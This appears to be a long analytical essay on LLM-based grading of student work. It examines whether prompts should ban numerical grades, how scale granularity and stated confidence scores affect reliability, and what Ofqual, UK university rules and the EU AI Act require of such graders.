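When code computes the total, a number still appears, but the model doesn't choose it directly. A single verdict can change the total a lot. The earlier output for the spoon answer rated C4 (the explanation is clear) "partly met", but a strict yes-or-no scheme has no middle option. The student gets 3 out of 4 if the model marks C4 as met and 2 out of 4 if it doesn't.

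There are four arguments for banning numerical grades: models may use fine scales inconsistently, a number may anchor the reviewer, a person should answer for the grade, and students may pay more attention to comments when no grade comes with them.

The arguments about reviewers and students only require hiding the model's grade. A developer could still have the model generate one and use it later to look for bias. The hidden grade should come after the comments or from a separate call, because a model that writes the grade first may write comments to fit it.

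### How many levels a model can use

The University of Zurich's scale had eleven levels, with nothing to distinguish most of them. A model might do better with fewer levels. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SciEntsBank, a set of short student answers to science questions. Experts' labels for these answers come in three versions, with two, three or five categories. One model, Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the answers with each set of categories.

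The model matched the experts on 76% of answers (kappa 0.51) with two labels, correct and incorrect, and on 57% (kappa 0.34) with five. Deng and colleagues describe the two-label agreement as strong, but a kappa of 0.51 is usually considered moderate.

Some of the fall in accuracy is due to chance, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options. Kappa corrects for this. Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, was about 51% with two labels and 35% with five. The model therefore achieved 25 of the 49 percentage points available above chance with two labels, and 22 of the 65 available with five. Agreement still got worse, but by less than the 19-point drop in accuracy suggests.

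The five labels also don't form a scale. Two of them, "contradictory" and "irrelevant", are different ways of being wrong, so a model that confuses them loses accuracy without misjudging how good the answer is. The study therefore shows that the model was worse at a more detailed classification, which is not quite the same as being worse at using a finer scale.

Using two labels would not remove the most common mistake either, which was confusing "correct" with "partially correct". SciEntsBank's two-label version counts a partially correct answer as incorrect, so the model still has to distinguish it from a correct one. A fairer test would merge the model's five-label verdicts into two and compare them with the verdicts it gives when offered only two labels. If the merged verdicts were just as accurate, the extra labels would not have reduced accuracy.

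*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates the range of a scale from its number of levels. People and LLMs scored the same responses from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. The shorter scales therefore didn't force coarser scores, since 4.35 out of 5 is as precise as 87 out of 100. Agreement between people and models was still highest on the 0–5 scale. The human comparison used only 150 items, which came from general benchmarks rather than student work. If the result carries over to grading, it is a reason to choose a short scale rather than to ban numbers.

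Using fewer levels also increases rounding error. Suppose the scores students deserve on a criterion are spread evenly between 0 and 1 point, and the grader always picks the nearest available level. The typical (root-mean-squared) rounding error is then h/√3, where h is half the gap between levels. With only 0 and 1 available, h is 0.5 and the typical error is 0.29 points. Adding a level at 0.5 halves the error to 0.14. Over four criteria with independent errors, the total is typically off by 0.58 points with two levels and by 0.29 with three.

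A yes-or-no scheme is therefore more accurate only if removing "partly met" prevents enough mistakes to make up for the rounding, which depends on the criterion. C2 (metal conducts heat faster) is close to a yes-or-no matter, so a middle level would mostly give the model another way to be wrong. Clarity comes in degrees, so rounding it to yes or no loses more information.

### The closest thing to a test of the ban

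No published experiment appears to test the grade ban on its own, or to compare numbers, level words and yes-or-no verdicts on the same work with the same rubric. The closest is *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025), in which GPT-4o graded students' proofs by mathematical induction in two ways. Under one prompt, the model gave a grade from 0 to 100. Under the other, it received a seven-item rubric and marked whether each item, such as proving the base case, applied. Code then computed the score, weighting the items equally.

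The rubric version was significantly more accurate on two of the four questions (p = 0.03 and p < 0.001), with no significant difference on the other two. Since there were four comparisons, the p = 0.03 result could easily be chance.

Even the stronger result can't be attributed to the ban, because the prompt that banned the overall grade also explained every rubric item, and its five worked examples listed rubric items instead of grades. The people who originally graded the proofs had used the same seven items. A model given the other prompt, which asked for a grade from 0 to 100, had to infer from five graded examples what those people were rewarding.

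To isolate the effect of the ban, a study could compare two prompts that use the same rubric and examples and ask for the same criterion verdicts, with one also asking for an overall mark at the end. If the verdicts were equally accurate, the ban would have no effect on the model's judgement. A third prompt could ask for the mark first, to test whether the model adjusts its verdicts to fit. These tests would be inexpensive, so it is odd that nobody seems to have run them.

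### Comments and grades in research on learning

The argument about students is older than LLMs. In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988), the psychologist Ruth Butler gave Israeli schoolchildren short thinking tasks over several sessions. Some received comments on their work, some grades and some both. Those who received only comments did better on later tasks, but adding a grade removed the benefit. Low achievers who received grades, with or without comments, also lost interest in the tasks, while high achievers stayed interested.

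Lipnevich and Smith's *Effects of Differential Feedback on Students' Examination Performance* (2009) is more relevant here because some participants believed a computer had written their feedback. The 464 psychology students wrote an exam essay and then revised it. Detailed feedback improved the essays a good deal, and it worked best without a grade or praise.

*A Meta-Analysis on the Impact of Grades and Comments on Academic Motivation and Achievement* (Koenka and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that students who received comments achieved more and were better motivated than students who received grades. Compared with no feedback, grades raised achievement but lowered motivation.

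This is decent evidence for withholding grades from students while they can still improve their work, but much weaker evidence for forbidding grades in the prompt. If the model writes comments and the teacher adds a 6 before returning the essay, the student is in the same position as Butler's children who received both comments and grades. To get the benefit, the school has to withhold or delay the grade, whether the model or the teacher produced it. The experiments also used carefully designed comments, and a vague or mistaken comment is unlikely to help just because it comes without a grade.

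### Grades under another name

If a school treats "secure" as a 6, it is still using numerical grades, and students will quickly work out the conversion. Replacing numbers with words also doesn't guarantee closer agreement between AI and human marks. In the OpRaise study, the combined AI mark often fell in a different degree class from the human mark. Corsi and colleagues told three models to choose a degree class before a mark, but this was the best strategy for only one of them.

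Still, a level word can be more useful than a number if it applies to a single criterion and the rubric defines it. Suppose "secure" on C2 means the student states that metal conducts heat faster and uses this to explain the sensation. A teacher can check both parts against the answer. A "secure" for the whole answer doesn't have this advantage over a number, and a ban on numerical grades that still allows it removes very little.

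Comments can also give grades in words. For example, "a solid upper second" refers to a British degree class. Software can search for class names and stock phrases such as "top marks", but it won't catch every hint.

### The overall impression remains

A ban on numerical grades restricts what the model writes, but the halo effect can still bias its comments. For example, the model may call a misconception "a minor slip" because the answer is fluently written.

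Banning numerical grades can make bias harder to find. With numerical scores, Kucia and colleagues could see that models marked grammar too harshly, and a developer could correct the average. Written comments are harder to average. To check whether a comments-only grader treats two groups of students equally, someone must first have people or another model rate the tone of the comments. This brings back the scale that the ban removed and adds the raters' own errors.

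Criterion verdicts largely avoid the problem, because anyone can count them. If the model returns "met" for C4 on 80% of long answers and 50% of short ones, and teachers find no such difference, the bias toward long answers is visible without any grades. Met or not met is therefore the easiest of the four versions to audit, but it is also the one in which a student can receive a mark without anyone having read the answer.

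The ban may affect the model's impression of the work. A model that has already written "8/10" may make its later comments match that score, so without one it might treat each criterion more independently. This is plausible, but the experiment that would test it is missing.

### The only number on the page

If the prompt bans grades but requires a stated confidence, the confidence figures may be the only numbers the reader sees. In the structured output for the spoon answer, the stated confidence was 70% for C1, 95% for both C2 and C3, and 60% for C4. These average 80%, which looks very much like a grade.

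Averaging the confidence scores would produce a nonsensical grade, because the 70% on C1 is confidence that the student did *not* meet the criterion. If the model became 95% sure of that, the average would rise to 86%, even though the answer had not improved and the case against it had become stronger. The verdicts add up to 2.5 out of 4, or 63%.

How often readers mistake the confidence figure for a score is unknown, but it's easy to make the mistake less likely. The interface can show the figures only to the reviewer, or replace them with a flag such as "check this verdict". If a percentage is necessary, the column could be headed "chance that this verdict is right", which is harder to misread as a score than "confidence: 95%". Students have little use for the figure and probably shouldn't see it.

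### What exam regulators require

The law in some places supports the argument that a person should be accountable for the grade, but the rules rarely depend on whether the model's output contains a number.

In September 2023, Ofqual confirmed to exam boards that AI may not be the sole marker (Ofqual, 2024). It cited the need for human judgement and the risk of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. In its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, the exam board Gateway Qualifications quotes the rule's underlying definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual published an updated policy on 16 July 2026 and announced that its regulatory approach "remains the same" (reproduced in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children).

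An LLM grader that returns only "met" or "not met" for each criterion and leaves code to add up the points would still appear to break this rule if no person judged the work. Ofqual doesn't count a marking system as AI when human experts have set out its marking rules and it can't adapt beyond them. Adding up points fits that description but the LLM's verdicts on the criteria don't, so moving the arithmetic to code does little to address a regulator's concern about judgement.

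The rule is less clear about how much a person must do. Williamson says regulation has yet to answer a key question about what type and degree of human involvement would be enough for accountability. A teacher who reads the evidence map, counts three "met" verdicts and types in 3 has technically set the mark, but may not have judged the answer.

The difference also matters for appeals. According to Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), students can challenge an exam mark and secure a review, which is harder to do fairly if the explanation for the mark is unreliable or missing. An evidence map could help the reviewer find the relevant passage, but it can't supply the reasons for a mark if the marker never formed any.

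### Academic judgement at universities

Ofqual's rules cover qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, while universities set their own rules for marking degrees. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) explains that English and Welsh universities have a different reason to keep a person involved. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints, cannot by law consider the parts of a complaint that concern academic judgement, so a student can't ask it to decide that an essay deserved a 68.

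The OIA defines academic judgement as judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe argues that the protection therefore depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. The OIA can examine who or what decided a mark, because that is a question of fact. When an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account of the marking more weight than a detection tool's result. Relying on the marker's account presumably becomes harder once AI is an official part of the process.

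A ban on grades helps if it makes the academic form a view, and some versions do this more than others. If the AI supplies only observations and quotations, the academic has to decide how good the work is, whereas a full set of verdicts lets them reach a mark by counting. But the version that demands the most thinking also saves the least time. Wonkhe makes the same point about any first pass by AI, which saves time only if the academic doesn't really redo the thinking. A university therefore can't take the full time saving and still claim that an expert judged every essay.

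### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" among its high-risk uses (reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*). High-risk systems must meet extra obligations, which apply to stand-alone systems, such as graders, from 2 December 2027 under recent amendments (summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

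A grader that avoids numbers can still be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe evaluation as typically "quantified or qualitative", so a verdict in words can count. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its evaluation contributes to a final grade or another decision about a student's path, including through coursework marks that count towards that grade. Feedback that only supports learning is outside the category. The same comments could therefore make a system high-risk if a teacher uses them to set the final grade, but not if the teacher uses them only to help a student revise.

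Having a teacher make the final decision doesn't change the classification either. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the draft, even though the rules for such systems require it. The draft's examples of high-risk systems include tools that only propose grades.

There are exceptions for systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. One covers narrow procedural tasks, and the draft again treats arithmetic as harmless by including tools that only average grades a student has already received. Another covers preparatory tasks. A grader that quotes relevant passages and leaves all judgement of level to the teacher might qualify, since it resembles the draft's exempt tools for extracting and organising information from university applications.

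Choosing which passages a teacher sees can influence the grade considerably, which weakens the case for an exemption. The draft has no example of such a grader. The exceptions don't apply to any system that profiles students, meaning that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate them, and the European Commission expects that educational systems on the high-risk list will often do this. A provider who still considers a grader exempt must document that assessment before putting the system on the market and must register the system.

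## Asking for a confidence score on each criterion

A stated confidence is meant to direct the reviewer's attention. If the model reports 95% confidence on C2 and 60% on C4 for the spoon answer, a teacher in a hurry will check C4 first. That helps only if verdicts at 60% are wrong more often than verdicts at 95%.

*Asking Back* (2026), a paper on watermarking AI models, used a judge prompt with fields for the verdict, confidence, evidence and reason, much like a structured grading prompt. The researchers logged the confidence scores but left them out of every result because they considered such scores poorly calibrated and only weakly related to correctness. Tests on grading mostly support their caution, although newer models and better prompts make the scores more reliable.

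### Three sources of confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one in the prompt, which gives its stated confidence. This method takes a single call and works with any model.

A second source is token probability. A model generates text by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If its verdict is "yes" and the variants of "yes" had a combined probability of 0.97, its confidence is 0.97. Developers often can't get these probabilities. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

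Even when the probabilities are available, they may hardly vary. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini return its verdicts in JSON, a structured data format. On three public benchmarks, over 99% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. By the time the model reaches the verdict field, it has usually written an analysis that almost determines the verdict, so the probability gives little indication of whether the analysis was right.

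The third source is agreement across repeated runs. The developer sends the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and counts how often the most common verdict appears. Four "met" verdicts out of five give a confidence of 0.8. Five runs cost five times as much as one. The score measures how consistent the verdicts are, so a model that misreads a criterion the same way every time gets a confidence of 1.

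### Three ways to measure it

The usual measures all need a set of verdicts that someone has already marked right or wrong. For verdict *i*, let *c* be the confidence, from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Software sorts the *n* verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

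ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared distance between each confidence figure and what happened:

Brier = (1/n) × sum of (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

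AUC, the same quantity as the AUROC used earlier for explanations, measures discrimination alone. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong verdict:

AUC = (pairs where the right verdict has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a teacher agrees with the model on C1 (70%), C2 (95%) and C3 (95%) of the spoon answer but not on C4 (60%). Pairing each correct verdict with the incorrect one gives three pairs. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in all three, so the AUC is 1. If the teacher instead disagrees only on C2, the incorrect verdict has the higher confidence in two pairs and the third is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC is 0.5/3, or 0.17.

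### Perfect calibration that finds no errors

A grader can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help to a reviewer. The table shows four invented graders that each get 74 of 100 verdicts right and differ only in the confidence they state. The last two split their verdicts into a group of 60, with 54 right, and a group of 40, with 20 right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
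| 0.90 every time | 0.16 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| 0.74 every time | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 on the group of 60, 0.50 on the group of 40 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 on the group of 60, 0.95 on the group of 40 | 0.23 | 0.240 | 0.75 |

The first grader is overconfident by 16 points. The second is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every verdict a confidence of 0.74 and 74% of them are right. But because the scores are all the same, they don't help a teacher find the 26 errors.

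The fourth grader has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, yet it would be more useful than the second. Its confidence scores are far too high, but the lower one picks out a group of verdicts, half of which are wrong. A developer who knows this can recalibrate the scores. The second grader gives every verdict the same confidence, so no adjustment can separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

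The second grader also provides a baseline for confidence scores. Anyone who knows a grader's accuracy *p* can attach *p* to every verdict and get a Brier score of p(1 − p), here 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. If a model's own confidence scores do worse than that, replacing them all with one constant would improve the Brier score.

### Seven models grading rubric items

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared the three sources on the task that matters here, deciding whether a student's answer satisfies a rubric item. They used seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters and three datasets:

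- RiceChem: 8,392 responses in long-answer chemistry, with 27 rubric items across four questions.
- SciEntsBank: 10,804 short science answers to 200 questions.
- Beetle: 3,559 answers about electricity and circuits, averaging about ten words.

The models stated their confidence as a number from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 1. They also ran each prompt five times to measure agreement.

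Stated confidence had the lowest ECE on every dataset, for both small and large models. It averaged 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeated runs and 0.235 for token probability. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues conclude that asking a model for its confidence is a practical way to identify reliable verdicts.

Their other results are much less encouraging. The table gives the averages for stated confidence. The column for a constant is p(1 − p), where p is the published accuracy, and the last column is the share of verdicts a school could accept automatically at a 10% error rate.

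| Models and dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant | AUC | Automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, RiceChem | 72.4% | 0.162 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.593 | 0.5% |
| Small, SciEntsBank | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 0.588 | 9.4% |
| Small, Beetle | 69.9% | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.210 | 0.570 | 3.4% |
| Large, RiceChem | 74.2% | 0.150 | 0.209 | 0.191 | 0.612 | 3.8% |
| Large, SciEntsBank | 78.3% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.170 | 0.639 | 31.0% |
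| Large, Beetle | 73.5% | 0.156 | 0.213 | 0.195 | 0.635 | 16.6% |

In all six rows, the stated confidence scores have a worse Brier score than a constant confidence score would. A constant fitted to each model separately would do slightly better than the shared one. The AUCs show that the stated scores contain only a little information about whether a verdict is correct. An AUC of 0.639 means that a correct verdict has higher confidence than an incorrect one in about 64 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 for guessing.

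The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average ECE of 0.100 and an AUC of 0.668. It did slightly better than the constant on RiceChem (0.182 against 0.187) and SciEntsBank (0.162 against 0.165), and slightly worse on Beetle. The comparison slightly favours the constant, because someone has to mark a sample of the model's verdicts to find the right value for it. But a school would need such a sample anyway before relying on the model's stated confidence scores.

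One reason for the weak discrimination is that most confidence scores are close to the maximum. For stated confidence and token probability, 86% of the scores were above 0.8. Repeated runs were unanimous for 89.5% of verdicts, so those verdicts all received a score of 1.

The bunching also explains most of the difference in ECE, because five matching votes count as certainty. The average confidence of the repeated runs was about 0.97, based on the published shares of unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two votes. Their average accuracy was about 0.74, and the gap of 0.23 is almost exactly the reported ECE. Lowering every score by the same amount would remove most of the calibration error without making the votes any better at finding mistakes.

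Token probability shows the same split between calibration and discrimination. Among the large models, it had the worst ECE of the three sources on every dataset but the highest AUC on two of them. Choosing a source by ECE alone would have ruled out the one that was slightly better at ranking verdicts.

### When repeated runs do better

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, compared the same three sources and ranked them differently by ECE. They had GPT-OSS-20B grade 4,562 SciEntsBank answers as correct or incorrect, used a tenth of them to recalibrate each source and tested on the rest. Repeated runs had the lowest ECE, at 0.029, followed by stated confidence at 0.051 and token probability at 0.096.

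Recalibration probably explains much of the reversal, since it removes the penalty for scores that are uniformly too high. The two studies also measured slightly different things. Cong and colleagues' scores estimate whether the student's answer is correct, not whether the model's verdict is. A confident "incorrect" becomes a score near 0, so the verdict helps rank the answers. The AUCs from this study therefore aren't comparable with those of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues.

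The model was right 70.4% of the time, so assigning 70.4% confidence to every verdict would have given a Brier score of 0.208. Repeated runs (0.186) and stated confidence (0.194) did modestly better than this, while token probability (0.218) did worse.

Cong and colleagues got a larger improvement by grouping answers with similar meanings and measuring how mixed the human marks were within each group. A classifier that combined the three sources with the answer's length had a Brier score of 0.172, and adding this measure reduced it to 0.138. Some answers, like the spoon answer on C1, are hard for anyone to mark consistently, and the human marks reflect this difficulty even where a model's own confidence may not. The method requires people to mark some answers to each kind of question first.

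If a school does use repeated runs, it has to decide how to turn them into a score. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, tested 14 measures of uncertainty on 14 grading tasks with 14 models, using five runs per answer. None of the measures was stated confidence. Some counted the grades, while others compared the wording of the justifications. The best on average was entropy, a simple measure of how spread out the grades are:

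uncertainty = −sum over grades of (share of runs giving that grade × log of that share)

Suppose five runs on a 0–3 scale grade one answer 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and another 2, 2, 2, 3, 1. The most common grade has three votes both times, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first answer and 0.95 for the second, because the second answer's other two votes are split. With yes-or-no criteria, though, entropy always ranks verdicts in the same order as a simple count of the majority.

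Entropy's average rank for discrimination was 4.7 out of 14, far from a clear win, and the best measure depended mostly on the question being graded. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader, comparing the wording of the justifications worked better than counting grades in the two datasets that Li and colleagues examined closely. Their main comparison reports ranks, so it doesn't show whether the best measure was good enough to use.

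Rerunning the same judge model seems to add little. Rao and Callison-Burch found that it produced only small changes, and they saw limited evidence that it corrects systematic errors. Different models can also share errors, so polling them may not produce more informative disagreement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes two answers that most human raters placed at the top level for accuracy and all five automated judges placed lower. In each case, the three LLM judges objected to the same claim. One of these claims was that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes, which is false of most sets sold under that name, so the judges may have been right. Either way, a developer could not have told from the judges' agreement that most human raters would disagree with them.

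*CalibratedRubric* (2026) tested keeping only the criteria on which three or more judges usually agreed. On one benchmark, this raised the judges' agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. But the correlation between how much the judges agreed on a criterion and how well they matched people was only 0.127. The judges also gave favourable verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and measuring agreement among judges can't detect leniency that they all share.

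### Overconfident judges

Stated confidence can be far less well calibrated than it was in the grading studies. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, 350 pairs of responses in which one is right and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly 49.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.39. Mistral-Nemo, a small model, chose correctly 20.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.74.

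Accuracy that far below 50% is odd when there are only two responses to choose from. The scoring may have counted ties as errors, or done the same with choices that changed with the order of the responses. Either would lower accuracy and exaggerate the overconfidence. JudgeBench is also difficult by design, and overconfidence tends to be worst on difficult material. Even so, of the 14 models, only DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had a better Brier score than they would have had by always giving their overall accuracy as their confidence. The other sources of confidence scores didn't help GPT-4o either. Its ECE was 0.47 with ten repeated runs and 0.45 with token probability.

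Some small models barely vary their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence over 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model asked to rate a partial solution from 0 to 99 typically gave 98 or 99. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from confidence scores like these.

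*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a partial explanation for overstated confidence, which it traced to a small group of internal components that raise the stated figure whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting just ten components improved calibration considerably. This suggests that a model can have some information about its likely errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

### Newer models and better prompts

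The figures have improved with newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a worse score of 0.143. Its stated confidence therefore clearly added information.

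But newer models did not always score well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

Discrimination is also easier on the benchmark than in grading. A quarter of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable without special access to the facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Another quarter are mathematics problems that nearly all the models handled well. A model can therefore do well by recognising the kind of question. This doesn't help in grading, where the verdicts on C1 for thirty spoon answers all concern the same question and the model has to identify which answers it has misread.

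Hsiao's study is closer to grading. Up to 18 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether summaries and other texts met a stated criterion. To an ordinary request for confidence, Hsiao added a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for "true", then for "false", before deciding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, calibration error on a set of factual-support tasks fell from 8.9% to 3.8%, and the confidence scores spread more evenly over the scale.

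Newer models kept their accuracy under the longer prompt, while older ones such as GPT-4o lost some. Stated confidence was also more reliable than token probability for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on criteria that people disagree about. Hsiao therefore considers the usual advice to prefer token probabilities outdated. The comparison was possible only with the GPT models, so the result may not hold for other model families.

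*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It asked six frontier models to match answers to authors of different ages. When DeepSeek V4 judged the answers in separate sessions without knowing who wrote them, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and stated the highest confidence. In other sessions, after learning who wrote them, it readily explained that it had relied on stereotypes about teenagers. A model that reports 95% confidence therefore isn't necessarily a more accurate grader than another model that reports 80%.

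No one appears to have repeated Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' test on individual rubric items with the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably make fewer errors and may give more accurate confidence scores. The scores could still be a poor way to find errors, because the errors that remain may be the ones to which the model gives high confidence.

### Reading the model's internal state

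If a model's internal state contains information that its stated confidence score leaves out, a developer could try to read it directly. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) did this with linear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model at one point in its processing, here the last token of the judgement. The researchers used thousands of judgements with known answers to choose weights that made the sum predict whether the verdict was right.

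The probes' confidence scores were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. On JudgeBench, which the probes hadn't seen in training, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.077 for Llama 70B and from 0.107 to 0.059 for Qwen 32B. Discrimination, or how well the scores separated correct verdicts from wrong ones, hardly changed. AUC went from 0.580 to 0.581 for Llama and from 0.692 to 0.712 for Qwen, and it fell from 0.645 to 0.620 for GPT-OSS-20B.

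The probes did worse than stated confidence on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. Most verdicts there were right, so a model that nearly always stated high confidence looked well calibrated, while the probes, which gave lower estimates, understated its accuracy. Similarly, in a school, a model's stated confidence of 95% might be accurate on C2, where almost every verdict is right, but far too high on C4.

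Most schools couldn't use this method. It requires access to the model's internal state, which commercial providers generally don't offer, and a large set of verdicts that someone has already checked. A new version of the model may also need a new probe.

### Whether reasons and quotations change the figure

It would be useful to know whether requiring reasons or quotations makes the model's confidence more accurate or only higher. A model that has written a persuasive case for "met" might give a higher confidence score because it treats its own text as further evidence.

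Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, proposed a version of this worry, in which a model settles on an answer early, generates text consistent with it, and becomes more confident because the text is consistent. Their experiment, with 47 trick questions and mainly one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't confirm it. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning.

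They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every level. The two results can't both be right for the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

Other evidence is mixed. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident. In the grading study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level from low to high barely changed its ECE or AUC. Radharapu and colleagues found that calibration improved when the prompt told judges to reason about their doubts and express them.

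Confidence may depend more on the wording of the reasoning than on its length. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used regression to relate phrases in the reasoning to confidence. In one model, hesitant phrases such as "wait perhaps" went with higher confidence, so a teacher who read "wait" as a sign of doubt would misjudge that model's confidence.

Hsiao's experiment comes closest to testing how giving reasons affects a judge. Calibration error fell sharply when Hsiao added the overconfidence warning and free-form reasoning together, so the warning alone could account for all of the improvement. Having the judge argue both sides instead of reasoning freely kept that improvement and spread the confidence scores out further.

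Every version of Hsiao's prompt for stated confidence contained the same instruction to quote evidence, so the study can't show what effect quoting has. No published experiment appears to have varied that instruction while measuring stated confidence. It would be easy to test this by requesting the same verdicts and confidence scores with and without an evidence map and comparing the AUCs.

Qi and colleagues instead used the quotations to calculate a new confidence score. Their software measures what share of the quoted text appears in the source, how often the steps of the analysis agree with the verdict, and how evenly the individual claims split. It combines these with simpler features, such as the length of the analysis and the number of words like "however". With GPT-4.1-mini, the combined score had an AUC of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91 on the three public benchmarks, compared with 0.37 to 0.52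 for token probability.

These are good results for a method that needs no extra calls, but they don't show that the quotations were responsible. Qi and colleagues don't report how well the quotation check does alone. A prompt that asked the model to reason step by step worked about as well as the structured one, with an AUC of 0.75 against the structured prompt's 0.71 on one benchmark and 0.66 against its 0.72 on another. The method also can't catch a wrong verdict when the analysis consistently supports it. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, 59% of the wrong verdicts came with analyses that were largely consistent with them.

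Their study also includes a rare comparison of stated confidence across criteria, using AI-written text about job applicants. The AUC was 0.85 for whether the text attributed any claims to the applicant, 0.74 for exaggerated promises, 0.63 for whether the claims were accurate and 0.61 for whether the skills mentioned were relevant. Stated confidence was least informative on the two criteria where the model made the most mistakes. The 0.85 is uncertain because the model was right on 98.7% of 476 samples, which leaves about six errors. A developer would have to test confidence separately for each criterion, and might need thousands of marked answers to find enough errors on the easy ones.

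### Combining the scores

Teachers usually want to know whether the whole assessment is right, so they may want to combine the criterion scores. If five verdicts each have a 0.9 chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The assessment then has a 41% chance of containing a mistake, even though each verdict looks safe on its own.

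Errors on the same answer are rarely independent. The structured output for the spoon answer cites "The wood keeps its warmth" for both C1 and C4. If the model has misinterpreted that sentence, both verdicts may be wrong. A halo effect can also shift several verdicts in the same direction.

Without independence, five scores of 0.9 give only a range for the chance that all five judgements are right. That chance is at most 0.9, if the model gets either everything right or everything wrong on each answer, and at least 1 − (5 × 0.1) = 0.5, if no answer has more than one error. For the spoon answer, multiplying the scores of 0.70, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 gives 0.38, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60.

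Multiplying the scores assumes that each one is calibrated. If the model gives each of five verdicts a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 74% of the time, the chance that all five are right, assuming independence, is 0.22, not 0.59. An error of 16 percentage points on each criterion becomes one of 37 points on the whole assessment. It is safer to count how often every verdict is right on a few hundred answers that teachers have already marked.

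If each of five verdicts has a true 0.9 probability of being correct, an answer gets half a wrong verdict on average, whether or not errors occur together. If errors are independent, about four in ten answers have at least one wrong verdict, usually just one. If errors always occur together, only one answer in ten is affected, but all five of its verdicts are wrong. A reviewer who checks one criterion per answer would catch every affected answer if errors always occur together, but would miss most of them if errors are independent.

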